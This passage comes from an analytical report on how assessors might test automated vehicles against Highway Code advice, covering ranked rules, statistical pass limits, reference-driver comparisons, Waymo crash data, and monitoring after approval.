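Rules ranked below that one don't affect the comparison. The vehicle may break a lower rule to satisfy a higher one, but never the other way round. Censi and colleagues also allow some pairs of rules to be unranked, in which case the rulebook may not determine which of two drives is better.

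Suppose that a van has stopped in the vehicle's lane and cars are coming the other way. The vehicle can squeeze past at once, leaving 0.7 metres beside the van, or wait 25 seconds for the oncoming cars to pass and then leave 1.2 metres. The assessor wants at least one metre, in case a door opens or somebody steps out. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Rule, from highest rank to lowest | Squeezing past | Waiting |
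|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0 | 0 |
| No breach of a specific legal prohibition | 0 | 0 |
| At least 1 metre from the van | 0.3 metres short | 0 |
| No delay | 0 | 25 seconds |

The paths first differ on the distance from the van, so waiting is better. A weighted sum can give the opposite result. Suppose that the assessor counts one penalty point for each second of delay and 40 for each metre of missing clearance:

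penalty = 40 × missing clearance + delay

Squeezing past scores 40 × 0.3 = 12 points and waiting scores 25, so squeezing past is better. If the weight on clearance is raised from 40 to 100, squeezing past scores 30 and waiting is better. But if the wait were 40 seconds, squeezing past would be better again. Whatever the weight, squeezing past scores better than waiting if the queue of oncoming cars is long enough.

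An examiner would probably agree with the rulebook here. DVSA expects drivers with an obstruction on their side of the road to be prepared to give way to approaching vehicles, and it treats passing too close to a stationary vehicle as a fault when there was room to leave a wider gap.

Rulebooks can also give unreasonable answers. If passing would leave a gap of 0.99 metres, one centimetre too little, and waiting would take ten minutes, the rulebook still ranks waiting above passing. The weighted sum gives 0.4 penalty points for passing and 600 for waiting, which is much closer to common sense. An assessor can reduce the problem by ignoring tiny shortfalls, as examiners do. A simulator with an error of 0.2 metres could not measure one centimetre anyway.

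Another remedy is to split the rule about clearance. Leaving at least 0.6 metres could rank above avoiding delay, and leaving the full metre could rank below it. The vehicle would then go at once in the ten-minute case. But it would also squeeze past in the original example, since 0.7 metres satisfies the higher rule and avoiding delay comes next. Splitting the rule brings back a trade-off between clearance and time, although people can see where the threshold is.

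Ranked rules give the assessor a definite test for excuses. A breach is excusable only if every alternative open to the vehicle would have violated a higher-ranked rule more. If the vehicle crosses the solid white line to leave more room for the cyclist riding at 18 km/h, the breach is not excusable, because waiting would have satisfied both rules. A vehicle with an ambulance behind it can mount the kerb only if the pavement is empty, there is nowhere else to pull in, and letting the ambulance through ranks above staying off the pavement.

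To apply this test, the assessor has to work out what else the vehicle could have done. In a simulator, they can rerun the same moment with the vehicle stopping, waiting or pulling in further on. Someone also has to choose the order of priority. The draft safety principles in *Automated vehicles* call for both obeying traffic law and acting to avoid harm, but do not rank them. The public process that Reed and colleagues want for goal functions would suit a ranked list, because people can debate an order without agreeing on weights.

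### Abuse and timidity

Developers could abuse these excuses. Under Myers and Saigol's criteria, a breach of traffic rules is not an automatic fail when another road user behaves unreasonably, so a developer has an interest in calling a lot of ordinary behaviour unreasonable. For example, a pedestrian who steps onto a zebra crossing without looking is careless, but not surprising. The assessor therefore needs to define reasonable behaviour before the test. Myers and Saigol cite one attempt at this, a set of formulas from Mobileye that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them.

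A vehicle can also create its own emergency. If it follows one second behind the van and the van brakes, swerving across a solid line may be the only way to avoid a crash. The breach would be excusable if the assessor considered only the moment of the swerve, but the vehicle made it necessary by leaving too short a gap ten seconds earlier. An assessor should refuse the excuse in such cases, or at least count the short gap as a separate serious fault.

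Strict scoring also has a drawback, because the easiest way to avoid breaking rules is to do very little. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Christian Wolmar (2026), a transport writer and long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, recalls overtaking a test vehicle that was stuck in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. A scoring program with no rule about delay would have given that vehicle full marks. Wolmar's account is a single anecdote, and the vehicle had a safety driver on board, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

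Excusing breaches would not have helped the vehicle, though, because it did not need to break a rule to proceed; Wolmar evidently got past without difficulty. It needed to be marked down for hesitating, as examiners already do with human drivers. Stopping and waiting when it is safe and reasonable to proceed is a serious fault, and fails a candidate just as jumping a red light does. DVSA thinks hesitation is unlikely to be dangerous unless it encourages other people to take risks, such as overtaking a stationary vehicle on a narrow street.

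Most timid driving is of this kind, so scoring hesitation deals with it without loosening any other rule. Excuses are then needed only to settle real conflicts between rules, so there is less reason to make them generous. A short published list would be enough, and the developer would have to show that an excuse applies.

An excuse should not erase the breach. In law, an excused infraction may still be an infraction, and a vehicle that needs excuses unusually often may be causing the situations that excuse it. Myers and Saigol's software keeps the recording of each drive separate from the scoring rules, so an assessor can score the same drives with and without excuses without rerunning the simulations. If excuses change the result for 30 drives out of 1,000, three experts could review all 30 in an afternoon.

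## Deciding whether the vehicle passes

Suppose an automated vehicle approaches a zebra crossing 10,000 times in simulation, each time with someone waiting on the kerb, and in four of those runs it drives past without giving way. Rule 195 advises drivers to give way to people waiting, but even careful drivers occasionally miss someone. To decide whether four is too many, the assessor needs a pass rule and should set it before running the tests.

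### Setting a limit for each situation

Myers and Saigol leave the first decision to the regulator, who sets how often, per hour of driving, a vehicle may cause an event of a given severity. The assessor then estimates how often each situation arises on real roads, and calculates:

acceptable rate per test = tolerated rate per hour ÷ number of times the situation occurs per hour

Suppose the regulator tolerates one ignored pedestrian in 500 hours of driving, or 0.002 per hour, and a vehicle working in a town finds someone waiting at a zebra crossing twice an hour. (Both figures are invented.) The vehicle may then ignore the pedestrian in at most 0.002 ÷ 2 = 0.001 of tests, or one in 1,000.

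Each limit covers events of the given severity or worse, so a vehicle can't meet its limit for short gaps by having collisions instead. The tests also need a realistic mix of conditions, with hesitant pedestrians and dark evenings as common in testing as they would be in service, so drives from a search program such as LawBreaker don't qualify.

The formula can be too lenient where a situation is rare. If a vehicle in the countryside finds someone waiting only once in 20 hours, its acceptable rate is 0.002 ÷ 0.05 = 0.04, so it may ignore one person in 25. It would ignore no more people per hour than the town vehicle, but it could be much more likely to ignore each person it finds waiting.

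Dividing situations more finely also loosens the standard, because each situation gets its own allowance. If the assessor splits the town crossings into wet and dry, and each kind occurs once an hour, the vehicle is allowed to ignore twice as many people. The regulator could prevent this by setting one total allowance for all crossings, and could protect the villagers by capping the acceptable rate for any single situation.

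### Who has to prove what

Tests only give an estimate of the true rate, so the assessor has to decide what to presume when the evidence is thin. The assessor can presume either that the vehicle exceeds the limit or that it meets the limit, until the tests show otherwise. Myers and Saigol use the conventional 5% threshold in both cases, so the tests overturn the presumption only if a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the presumption is true.

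Their example is a severe outcome with a limit of one in 10 million tests, which they base on an estimate of 1.7 fatal crashes per 10 million hours of driving in the UK. The assessor runs 10 million tests. A vehicle exactly at the limit would have one severe outcome on average, and the chance of exactly k is e^(−1) ÷ k!, which gives these figures:

| Severe outcomes in 10 million tests | Chance of this many or fewer at the limit | Chance of this many or more at the limit | What the tests show |
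|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | Neither safe nor unsafe |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.26 | Neither |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.08 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.02 | Unsafe |

A vehicle exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of a perfect score, so a perfect score does not show that a vehicle is safe enough.

Myers and Saigol give 0.18 as the probability of two severe outcomes. This is the probability of exactly two, but the test should use the probability of two or more, which is 0.26. They are still right that two severe outcomes would not show the vehicle to be unsafe. With the correct method, even three would not, because a vehicle at the limit has a 0.08 probability of three or more.

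Any result from zero to three severe outcomes is therefore inconclusive, and whether the vehicle passes depends on what the assessor presumes. If the assessor presumes that the vehicle is safe, a vehicle that causes severe outcomes at three times the tolerated rate still has about a 65% chance of passing. If the assessor presumes that it is unsafe, no vehicle can pass with only 10 million tests.

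British law seems to favour the stricter presumption, because ministers can authorise a vehicle only if it satisfies the self-driving test in the 2024 Act. But a developer would struggle to meet that burden for deaths with tests alone.

### Why breaches of advice are easier to test

When the assessor presumes that the vehicle exceeds the limit, the number of tests it must complete without a failure is roughly:

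clean tests needed = 3 ÷ acceptable rate

The 3 comes from the 5% threshold, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. A limit of one in 10 million requires 30 million clean tests, while a limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000. If each simulated approach to a crossing lasts 20 seconds, one computer running in real time would need 19 years for 30 million tests but only 17 hours for 3,000.

Advisory rules are practical to test because a regulator can reasonably tolerate a vehicle ignoring a pedestrian far more often than causing a death. The limit on how often it may happen is therefore higher, and a modest number of tests can show whether the vehicle meets it.

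However, good vehicles will often fail if the assessor requires a perfect score. A vehicle that ignores one waiting pedestrian in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. With 10,000 tests, the assessor can allow up to four failures, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would do that well only 3% of the time. The vehicle that ignored four people therefore passes. In this longer test, a vehicle that ignores one pedestrian in 2,000 passes 44% of the time, and one that ignores one in 10,000 nearly always passes.

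These calculations assume that the tests are independent samples of what the vehicle would meet on the road, so running the same approach 3,000 times does not count as 3,000 tests.

### Minor breaches and serious crashes

Where serious outcomes are too rare to measure, Myers and Saigol suggest using the rate of less serious ones, such as reduced safety margins. They cite a common principle in health and safety management that minor accidents tend to rise and fall with major ones. If this holds for automated vehicles, a low rate of minor breaches would also show that serious crashes are rare.

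The principle is plausible for some faults. A vehicle that often follows too closely will eventually fail to stop in time. But other faults cause serious crashes without causing minor breaches first. A vehicle can give way at every crossing and still fail to recognise somebody lying in the road, because the two tasks make different demands on its software.

Passing distance and collision counts can favor different versions of the same software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a new version of Waymo's software that had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian scenarios. The older version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked harder and earlier. An assessor measuring passing distance would probably have preferred the new version despite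 the additional collisions. Waymo kept the change because the new version drove more cautiously and still met the company's standard.

A low rate of ignored advice is therefore good evidence about how considerately a vehicle drives, but only weak evidence about deaths. The assessor should report the two separately.

### Failing on any breach

The simplest pass criterion is to fail the whole system after one breach. Myers and Saigol apply this to their prescriptive rules, arguing that breaking a rule that should never be broken reveals a design flaw. They leave open whether a regulator should ever accept a system with a known flaw.

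The drawback is that the result depends on how much testing the assessor does. A vehicle that breaks a rule once in 10,000 drives has a 10% chance of failing a test of 1,000 drives and a 95% chance of failing one of 30,000. Developers would have good reason to ask for short tests. Requiring zero violations is also stricter than the 2024 Act, which requires only an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions.

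A statistical limit avoids both problems but can hide a fault that mainly affects one group. Suppose five of the 10,000 people waiting at the crossing used wheelchairs, and the four people the vehicle ignored were all among those five. The overall rate would be within the limit, but the vehicle would have ignored 80% of the wheelchair users.

A reasonable compromise is to investigate every breach without automatically failing the vehicle for it. The assessor can rerun the scenario many times, then change one detail at a time. If the vehicle repeatedly ignores a wheelchair user but gives way to a standing adult in the same place, it has a design flaw and should fail, however rare the situation. The same approach suits a case where the vehicle passes close to a cyclist when it didn't have to, since one such pass in many thousands of drives may not justify rejecting the whole system.

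Meeting every statistical limit also becomes harder as the number of limits grows. A vehicle with a 95% chance of passing each of 50 separate tests has only an 8% chance of passing all of them. The assessor can run more trials of each situation, so that good vehicles pass more reliably, or allow a retest with new cases.

### No worse than a reference driver

Waymo compares its vehicle with a computer model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the danger as it develops. The tests cover emergencies that someone else causes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry. Before starting driverless services in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, the company ran more than 13,000 of these scenarios in simulation, 48% of which involved pedestrians or cyclists.

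Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. In each group, the vehicle had to have no more collisions, and no more events likely to cause serious injury, than the model. It also had to meet this standard across all the scenarios with vehicles, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists. They report that the vehicle met all these requirements.

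The vehicle did not have to match the model in every scenario, partly because the model has an unfair advantage. The software simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best outcome, whereas a human has to choose one without knowing how it will end. The scenarios are grouped, with about 370 in each group on average. That is enough to even out some luck, but the groups are still small enough to prevent good results with cars from masking bad results with cyclists.

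The model is a demanding standard in one respect, because it always watches the road and no real driver does. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. But Waymo chooses how quickly the model reacts, and so how hard the test is. It uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, and says it tightens both over time. A regulator that adopted this method would need to set the reaction times itself.

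Myers and Saigol object to reference drivers in general for two reasons. First, somebody has to build the model and show that it is right, which in effect requires the regulator to write a driving program. Second, if a vehicle must match the model in every scenario, developers may have to copy the model's way of driving. Waymo's use of groups deals with much of the second objection, but not the first.

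Waymo's test counts only collisions and likely injuries, so the four people left waiting on the kerb would not affect the result. This is the main problem with using the test for advisory rules. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur in real traffic, so the results can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

Reference models could cover more of ordinary driving. In *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo Conference interview* (Iggulden, 2024), the Waymo scientist Azadeh Dinparastdjadid gives getting too close to other road users as an example of hazardous behaviour, and describes further models intended to represent good driving. Such a model would add little at a zebra crossing, because a driver who follows Rule 195 always gives way, so comparing the vehicle with the model would amount to counting its breaches of the rule. It would help more where the Code gives no figure,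 such as when deciding how much to slow down beside a group of children.

### Ten times safer, and never worse

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American campaign group founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposed a much higher standard in *Safety First, Always*. Under its "Gain & Guard Rule", a vehicle's average rates of death, injury and crashes would have to be no more than a tenth of human drivers' rates before full commercial deployment. The average would cover all the conditions in which the vehicle is approved to drive, with more weight given to those in which it drives most. The vehicle also could not have higher rates than humans in any one set of conditions.

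Marco Conner, who helped develop the rule, explains in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that the second requirement stops good performance in a few areas from making up for unacceptable performance elsewhere. He regards tenfold as a minimum that should eventually rise to a hundredfold.

The usual objection is that waiting for such safe vehicles would lead to more deaths. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by Andrew Miller, who contributed to the proposal, cites 2017 modelling by the research organisation RAND. RAND found that deploying vehicles when they are only somewhat better than humans saves more lives over thirty years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. In response, the campaign proposes allowing supervised pilots earlier, with vehicles that are, for example, two or four times safer than humans.

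Miller argues that Waymo already meets the tenfold standard, citing company figures of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks. A 94% reduction is about seventeenfold, but an 82% reduction is less than sixfold. If the rule applies to injuries of every severity, as its wording suggests, Waymo does not yet meet it.

Miller's own main reservation is about measurement. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million vehicle-miles. He also gives annual totals of about 40,000 deaths and 2.4 million injuries, which imply around one injury every 1.7 million miles. Applying the earlier rule for clean tests to these rates gives the distance a vehicle would have to cover without a single death or injury:

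| Outcome | Distance to show it is no worse than humans | Distance to show it is ten times safer |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 300 million miles | 3 billion miles |
| Injury | 5 million miles | 50 million miles |

The "never worse" requirement applies to each set of operating conditions, so the vehicle would have to drive the full distance in the first column under each set. Few developers could collect 300 million miles of driving at night in the rain. As Miller points out, with too little data regulators might ban a good vehicle because of one unlucky crash, or dismiss a real problem as bad luck.

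He proposes judging each set of conditions on more common events, including injuries, insurance claims and unlawful behaviour that harms nobody. The campaign's framework already has a separate scheme for persistent offences, such as blocking pedestrian crossings, which can lead to suspension even without a crash. A British regulator could extend the idea to advice as well as law, and count how often vehicles drive past people waiting to cross.

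The four pass rules give different results for the vehicle that ignored four people in 10,000 tests and hit nobody.

| Pass rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fail on any breach | Fail | It ignored four people |
| At most one breach in 1,000, with 5% significance | Pass | A vehicle at the limit would do this well only 3% of the time |
| No more collisions than the reference driver | Pass | It had no collisions |
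| Ten times safer, never worse | No verdict | 10,000 simulated approaches are too few to measure crash rates |

Of the four, the statistical limit looks the most useful for advice, provided the assessor also investigates each breach. The reference driver is better suited to emergencies. The campaign's rule makes more sense as a condition for expanding a service than as a test before launch.

### Why Britain declined a numerical target

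The Department for Transport decided against a numerical standard for its safety principles, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to the safest few per cent of them. It gave several reasons in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*.

Proving that a vehicle met the target would take large amounts of data, and Britain has no self-driving vehicles in service at scale. The department expects pilots to be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark would also be hard to set, because risk varies between types of road and official statistics may not cover every kind of collision. Problems with data collection in some police forces make local comparisons even less reliable. Collision figures also come too late, because ministers have to decide whether to authorise vehicles before they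 are widely used.

These are good reasons not to require a percentage cut in collisions before launch, and the mileage figures for deaths support them. They are much weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether. Checking a vehicle against a limit of one ignored pedestrian in 1,000 takes a few thousand simulated tests and no police records, and it can be done before authorisation. The benchmark comes from Rule 195. Someone still has to decide how many ignored pedestrians are acceptable, which is awkward, and ministers may prefer not to do it in public.

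Critics of the behavioural approach want evidence of results. CIHT (2026), a professional body for people who work in highways and transport, argued in its response that automated vehicles should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries, and do more than match careful human drivers. Some respondents to the department's 2025 call for evidence similarly wanted assessments to focus on measurable outcomes instead of direct comparisons with human drivers, because assessors judge humans and automated vehicles in different ways, according to the summary of responses, also called *Automated vehicles*. One suggested alternative to the "careful and competent" standard was to require vehicles to be ten times safer than a human driver.

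Others doubted that simulated or structured tests could reflect conditions on uncontrolled roads, or objected to relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. They compared this reliance unfavourably with how governments license drivers and regulate medicines.

As critics point out, good behaviour in a test does not guarantee fewer deaths. They would prefer evidence that deaths have fallen, but nobody can measure that before the vehicles are on the road, so regulators can't use it for the first authorisation. Regulators can use it later to decide whether a service expands or continues, and the yearly monitoring required by the 2024 Act could supply it.

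The further guidance that techUK wants would be a good place to set limits on particular breaches. The department expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027, so it still has time to add them.

### What a fixed test leaves out

A human who passes a driving test has driven in front of an examiner for less than an hour. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that this is enough only because society already knows a great deal about humans. The minimum age and supervised lessons give some assurance of maturity, and the examiner briefly watches the candidate's behaviour. Together with compulsory insurance, these checks indirectly cover abilities that the test does not measure, such as using common sense in an unfamiliar situation.

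No equivalent exists for software. A predetermined test can include a fallen tree or a police officer directing traffic, but passing it shows only that the vehicle can handle those situations. The result may be a poor guide to how the vehicle would respond to something the test left out. Adding scenarios reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Koopman and Wagner illustrate this with a developer who has collected data from 100 million miles of driving. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those data. Suppose there are 1,000 (an invented number) kinds of event, each this rare. About 370 of them will be missing from the data, and together the missing ones will occur about once every 270,000 miles. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 100 miles a day would meet one about every three days.

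Waymo's experience suggests that scenario libraries do have such gaps. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on an occasion in road trials when a safety driver took control and another road user had caused the conflict. Waymo's scenario library did not cover 106 (25%) of them. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library did not include. Waymo found these gaps only by driving on real roads, and then added new scenarios.

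This is an argument against relying on a test alone, but Koopman and Wagner still consider testing essential. They would let a developer launch if tests, sound engineering and a strong safety culture gave it a reasonable expectation of safety, as long as it then investigated near misses and corrected their causes without waiting for deaths. An assessor can take the same approach to advice and treat a pass as grounds for a limited launch.

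### Training to the test

A published test creates another problem, because developers can tune a vehicle to pass the test instead of to drive well. This need not be deliberate. Koopman and Wagner warn that developers may take a shortcut or mismanage files, and so train the software on data meant for checking its safety. The software may then do well because it was trained on the test data.

If every test at a zebra crossing puts the pedestrian exactly one metre from the kerb, a vehicle could learn to give way for somebody at that distance but not for somebody half a metre further back. The assessor can reduce this risk by publishing the rule and the range of values, then drawing new values for each test. Developers would know that the pedestrian might stand anywhere up to two metres from the kerb, but they wouldn't know the exact distance in any given test.

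Hidden cases also let the assessor check for overtraining on the published ones. If a vehicle ignores three people in 10,000 published tests and 30 in 10,000 hidden tests drawn from the same range, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The vehicle would meet a limit of one in 1,000 on the published cases but clearly exceed it on the hidden ones, and the hidden result should count.

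Keeping the test cases secret makes it harder for developers and the public to learn what standard a vehicle has to meet, which they are entitled to know. The assessor can mostly solve this problem by publishing the scoring rules and a set of practice cases. If a vehicle fails, its developer should also receive the recordings so that it can challenge a mistake. The recordings reveal the test cases, so the assessor needs new ones for the next attempt.

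Fixed cases remain useful for tracking changes in the software. Kusano and colleagues point out that versions of a vehicle are difficult to compare when the test adapts to each one. The assessor can therefore keep a fixed set of cases for comparing versions and use new cases for the pass decision.

Even with fresh test cases, a developer can keep resubmitting a vehicle until it passes by luck. A vehicle exactly at the limit of one breach in 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If the developer submits ten versions with trivial changes, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The assessor should therefore record every attempt, ask what the developer changed after each failure, and require a longer test if the changes were trivial.

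## Comparing test results with behaviour on public roads

An assessor who passes a vehicle is predicting how it will drive on real roads. The easiest way to check that prediction is to count crashes. Waymo's robotaxis are doing very well by that measure, but good crash figures are only partial evidence of good driving.

### Crash rates for Waymo's robotaxis

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most useful independent study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, supported it. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in four urban areas with nobody in the driver's seat. They had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence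 interval: 60% to 75% lower).

The hardest part was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to tell the federal regulator about any contact, however slight, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. Across all companies, 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. The test is subjective, but they counted the doubtful cases, which made Waymo's record look worse.

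| Urban area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where the human crash rate was highest, but this mix of cities barely exaggerated the overall result. When the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city, the reduction is 67%. The gap between cities does matter when predicting results elsewhere. San Francisco is probably a better guide to London than Phoenix, and the reduction there was only about half as large.

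The comparison also leaves out freeways, and its human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so Waymo may have driven more on slow streets. Its 81% lower rate of injury crashes is also partly due to empty cars, because 31 of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison uses the average-driver standard that Parliament rejected. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a deployment "safe".

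IIHS president David Harkey concludes in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems right. Waymo makes a larger claim, as the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026) shows, but it covers only serious crashes, so both claims can be true.

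The crash data do bear on some advice, such as keeping a good following distance. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, as one would expect if they follow that advice. Other drivers hit them from behind 13 times, which is 40% less often per mile than for human drivers, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. This is still more encouraging than Goodall's older finding that automated vehicles were struck from behind far more often than human-driven ones.

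The data on cyclists are nearly useless because Waymo had only three crashes with them. That is 1.19 times the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo claims 82% fewer cyclist crashes with injuries, according to *Automated vehicles*. The two figures count different things, and three crashes are too few to show which gives the better picture.

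### Failures that crash counts missed

An opinion piece in Streetsblog lists problems that crash statistics leave out, including robotaxis passing school buses and blocking cycle lanes or emergency responders. Some of these are illegal, so not all of them show a gap between law and advice.

School buses are the clearest case. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended. By late November 2025, the Austin school district had counted 19 times that a Waymo had illegally passed one of its buses since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software that month and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported further cases after the update. A test of specific legal prohibitions should have revealed this problem if it included enough school buses.

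The same manoeuvre would be legal in Britain, where Rule 209 of the Highway Code only advises drivers to go carefully and slowly past a stationary school bus. A British assessor therefore can't apply American violation counts directly. It would be more useful to assess how fast the vehicle passes the bus and whether it is ready to stop for a child.

Driving fast through a construction zone is harder to classify. It breaks the law if the vehicle exceeds a temporary limit or disobeys a mandatory sign. If the vehicle stays within the limit but passes close to workers, it may be failing to follow advice or driving carelessly. An assessor needs to know the vehicle's speed, what the signs said and where the workers were before choosing a category.

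In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, Streetsblog reports. The law covers part of this problem. In Britain, obstructing an emergency worker without a reasonable excuse is an offence, but most of Rule 219 of the Highway Code, on how to let emergency vehicles pass, is advice. A vehicle that stops because it does not understand a firefighter's hand signal could be breaking the law or only failing to follow the advice.

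A crash in January 2026 is a better example of a case where an automated vehicle may not have followed advice. A Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked car, that its vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. Even if the car responded better than the modelled driver would have, it may have been going too fast before the child appeared, which Waymo's comparison doesn't cover.

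| Behaviour | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus with its signals on | Broken law | Ignored advice, if the vehicle passes too fast |
| Exceeding a temporary limit at roadworks | Broken law | Broken law |
| Failing to make room for an ambulance | Usually broken law | Usually ignored advice |
| Driving within the limit but too fast for a school at drop-off time | Possibly careless driving | Ignored advice, possibly careless driving |
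| Edging into a small gap in traffic | Disputed norm, unless someone else has priority | Disputed norm, unless someone else has priority |

### More assertive robotaxis

The last row of the table became relevant in practice in 2025, when Waymo's cars began to drive less timidly. A Waymo product manager told The Wall Street Journal that the company was making them "confidently assertive" because it needed to do so to expand in busy San Francisco. The newspaper described cars that pulled away as soon as a light turned green and drove more like New York taxis. The IIHS crash data end in December 2024, so they do not show how this change affected safety.

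Undue hesitation is a fault, and assertiveness is one only when it inconveniences other drivers. A car that merges into a small gap without making anyone slow down has made progress without being discourteous. If the driver behind has to brake, the car has saved its passenger a few seconds by delaying someone else. An assessor can record how hard the following driver brakes after each merge and compare the results before and after a software update.

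Local custom complicates the judgement. Where everyone edges forward at junctions, a car that does the same is easy to predict. But this is only what Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call an empirical expectation, a belief about what drivers do, and people may still think that drivers ought to wait. Under Britain's draft principle 10, any human drivers a developer uses for comparison should follow traffic rules, which also limits how far the developer can appeal to custom.

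Assertive driving can also break the law. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not issue a ticket because there was no driver, so a regulator who relied on tickets would not have learned of the violation.

### A road test of British rules in 2021

In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) assessed three production cars on public roads against what they counted as 23 rules of Britain's Highway Code. The cars were a 2018 Vauxhall Insignia, a 2019 Mitsubishi Shogun Sport and a 2020 BMW 740Li. All three had driver-assistance features, such as automatic braking, but needed a human driver.

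The researchers first rewrote each rule in structured English and in logic, and drew it as a flow chart. They then looked up what the manufacturer said the cars could do and spent three weeks testing them in and around London, using a padded mannequin for the riskier pedestrian tests. They rated the results red, amber or green and broke the rules into 28 requirements.

| Car | Met | Not met | No relevant feature |
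|---|---|---|---|
| Vauxhall | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Mitsubishi | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| BMW | 15 | 13 | 0 |

None of the cars recognised a pedestrian crossing. The BMW never correctly identified a pedestrian, and sometimes mistook one for a small stationary vehicle. It also repeatedly read the same 30 mph sign as 80, and would change lanes across a double solid white line. The Mitsubishi did best at avoiding pedestrians, but often braked hard for people who would have been out of its way by the time it arrived.

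The totals are a poor measure of driving. They give the same weight to avoiding a pedestrian as to warning of traffic jams, and do not separate legal requirements from advice. The study used one car of each model, and the published results mostly omit the number of trials. A missing feature also matters less in a car whose driver is supposed to be watching the road.

Since then, robotaxis have taken over the whole driving task in several American cities, so "no relevant feature" is no longer an acceptable result for anything within their operating limits. The Code was also revised in January 2022, after the study. In 2021, the main question was whether a car could detect a crossing at all. An assessor can now ask what a car does when it detects someone waiting beside a crossing. The step worth keeping from the study is the last one, in which the researchers took the cars out and compared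 their behaviour with the rule.

### What to log after approval

*In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British transport research company TRL, argues that traffic safety statistics are not enough to monitor automated vehicles. It recommends combining *lagging indicators*, such as injuries, which appear after harm has happened, with *leading indicators*, which can warn of harm beforehand. Breaches of advice are natural leading indicators, although a low rate of breaches is only weak evidence of a low death rate.

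A vehicle can't usefully log every breach of the Code. The best ones to log are easy to measure, endanger or inconvenience someone else, and happen often enough to count. For each type of breach, the vehicle should also log every opportunity to commit it, including those where it drove well.

| Advice | Opportunity | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Leave room for cyclists (Rule 163) | Each cyclist passed at up to 30 mph | A gap under 1.5 metres |
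| Give way at zebra crossings (Rule 195) | Each approach with someone waiting | Driving past them |
| Keep a safe following distance (Rule 126) | Each minute behind another vehicle on a faster road | Time spent under two seconds behind, or four in the wet |
| Keep pedestrian crossings clear (Rule 192) | Each queue that reaches a crossing | Stopping on the crossing |
| Let emergency vehicles pass (Rule 219) | Each encounter with flashing lights or a siren | Delaying the emergency vehicle |

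The log should also record hesitation, measured by how long the vehicle stays still when it could proceed safely and legally.

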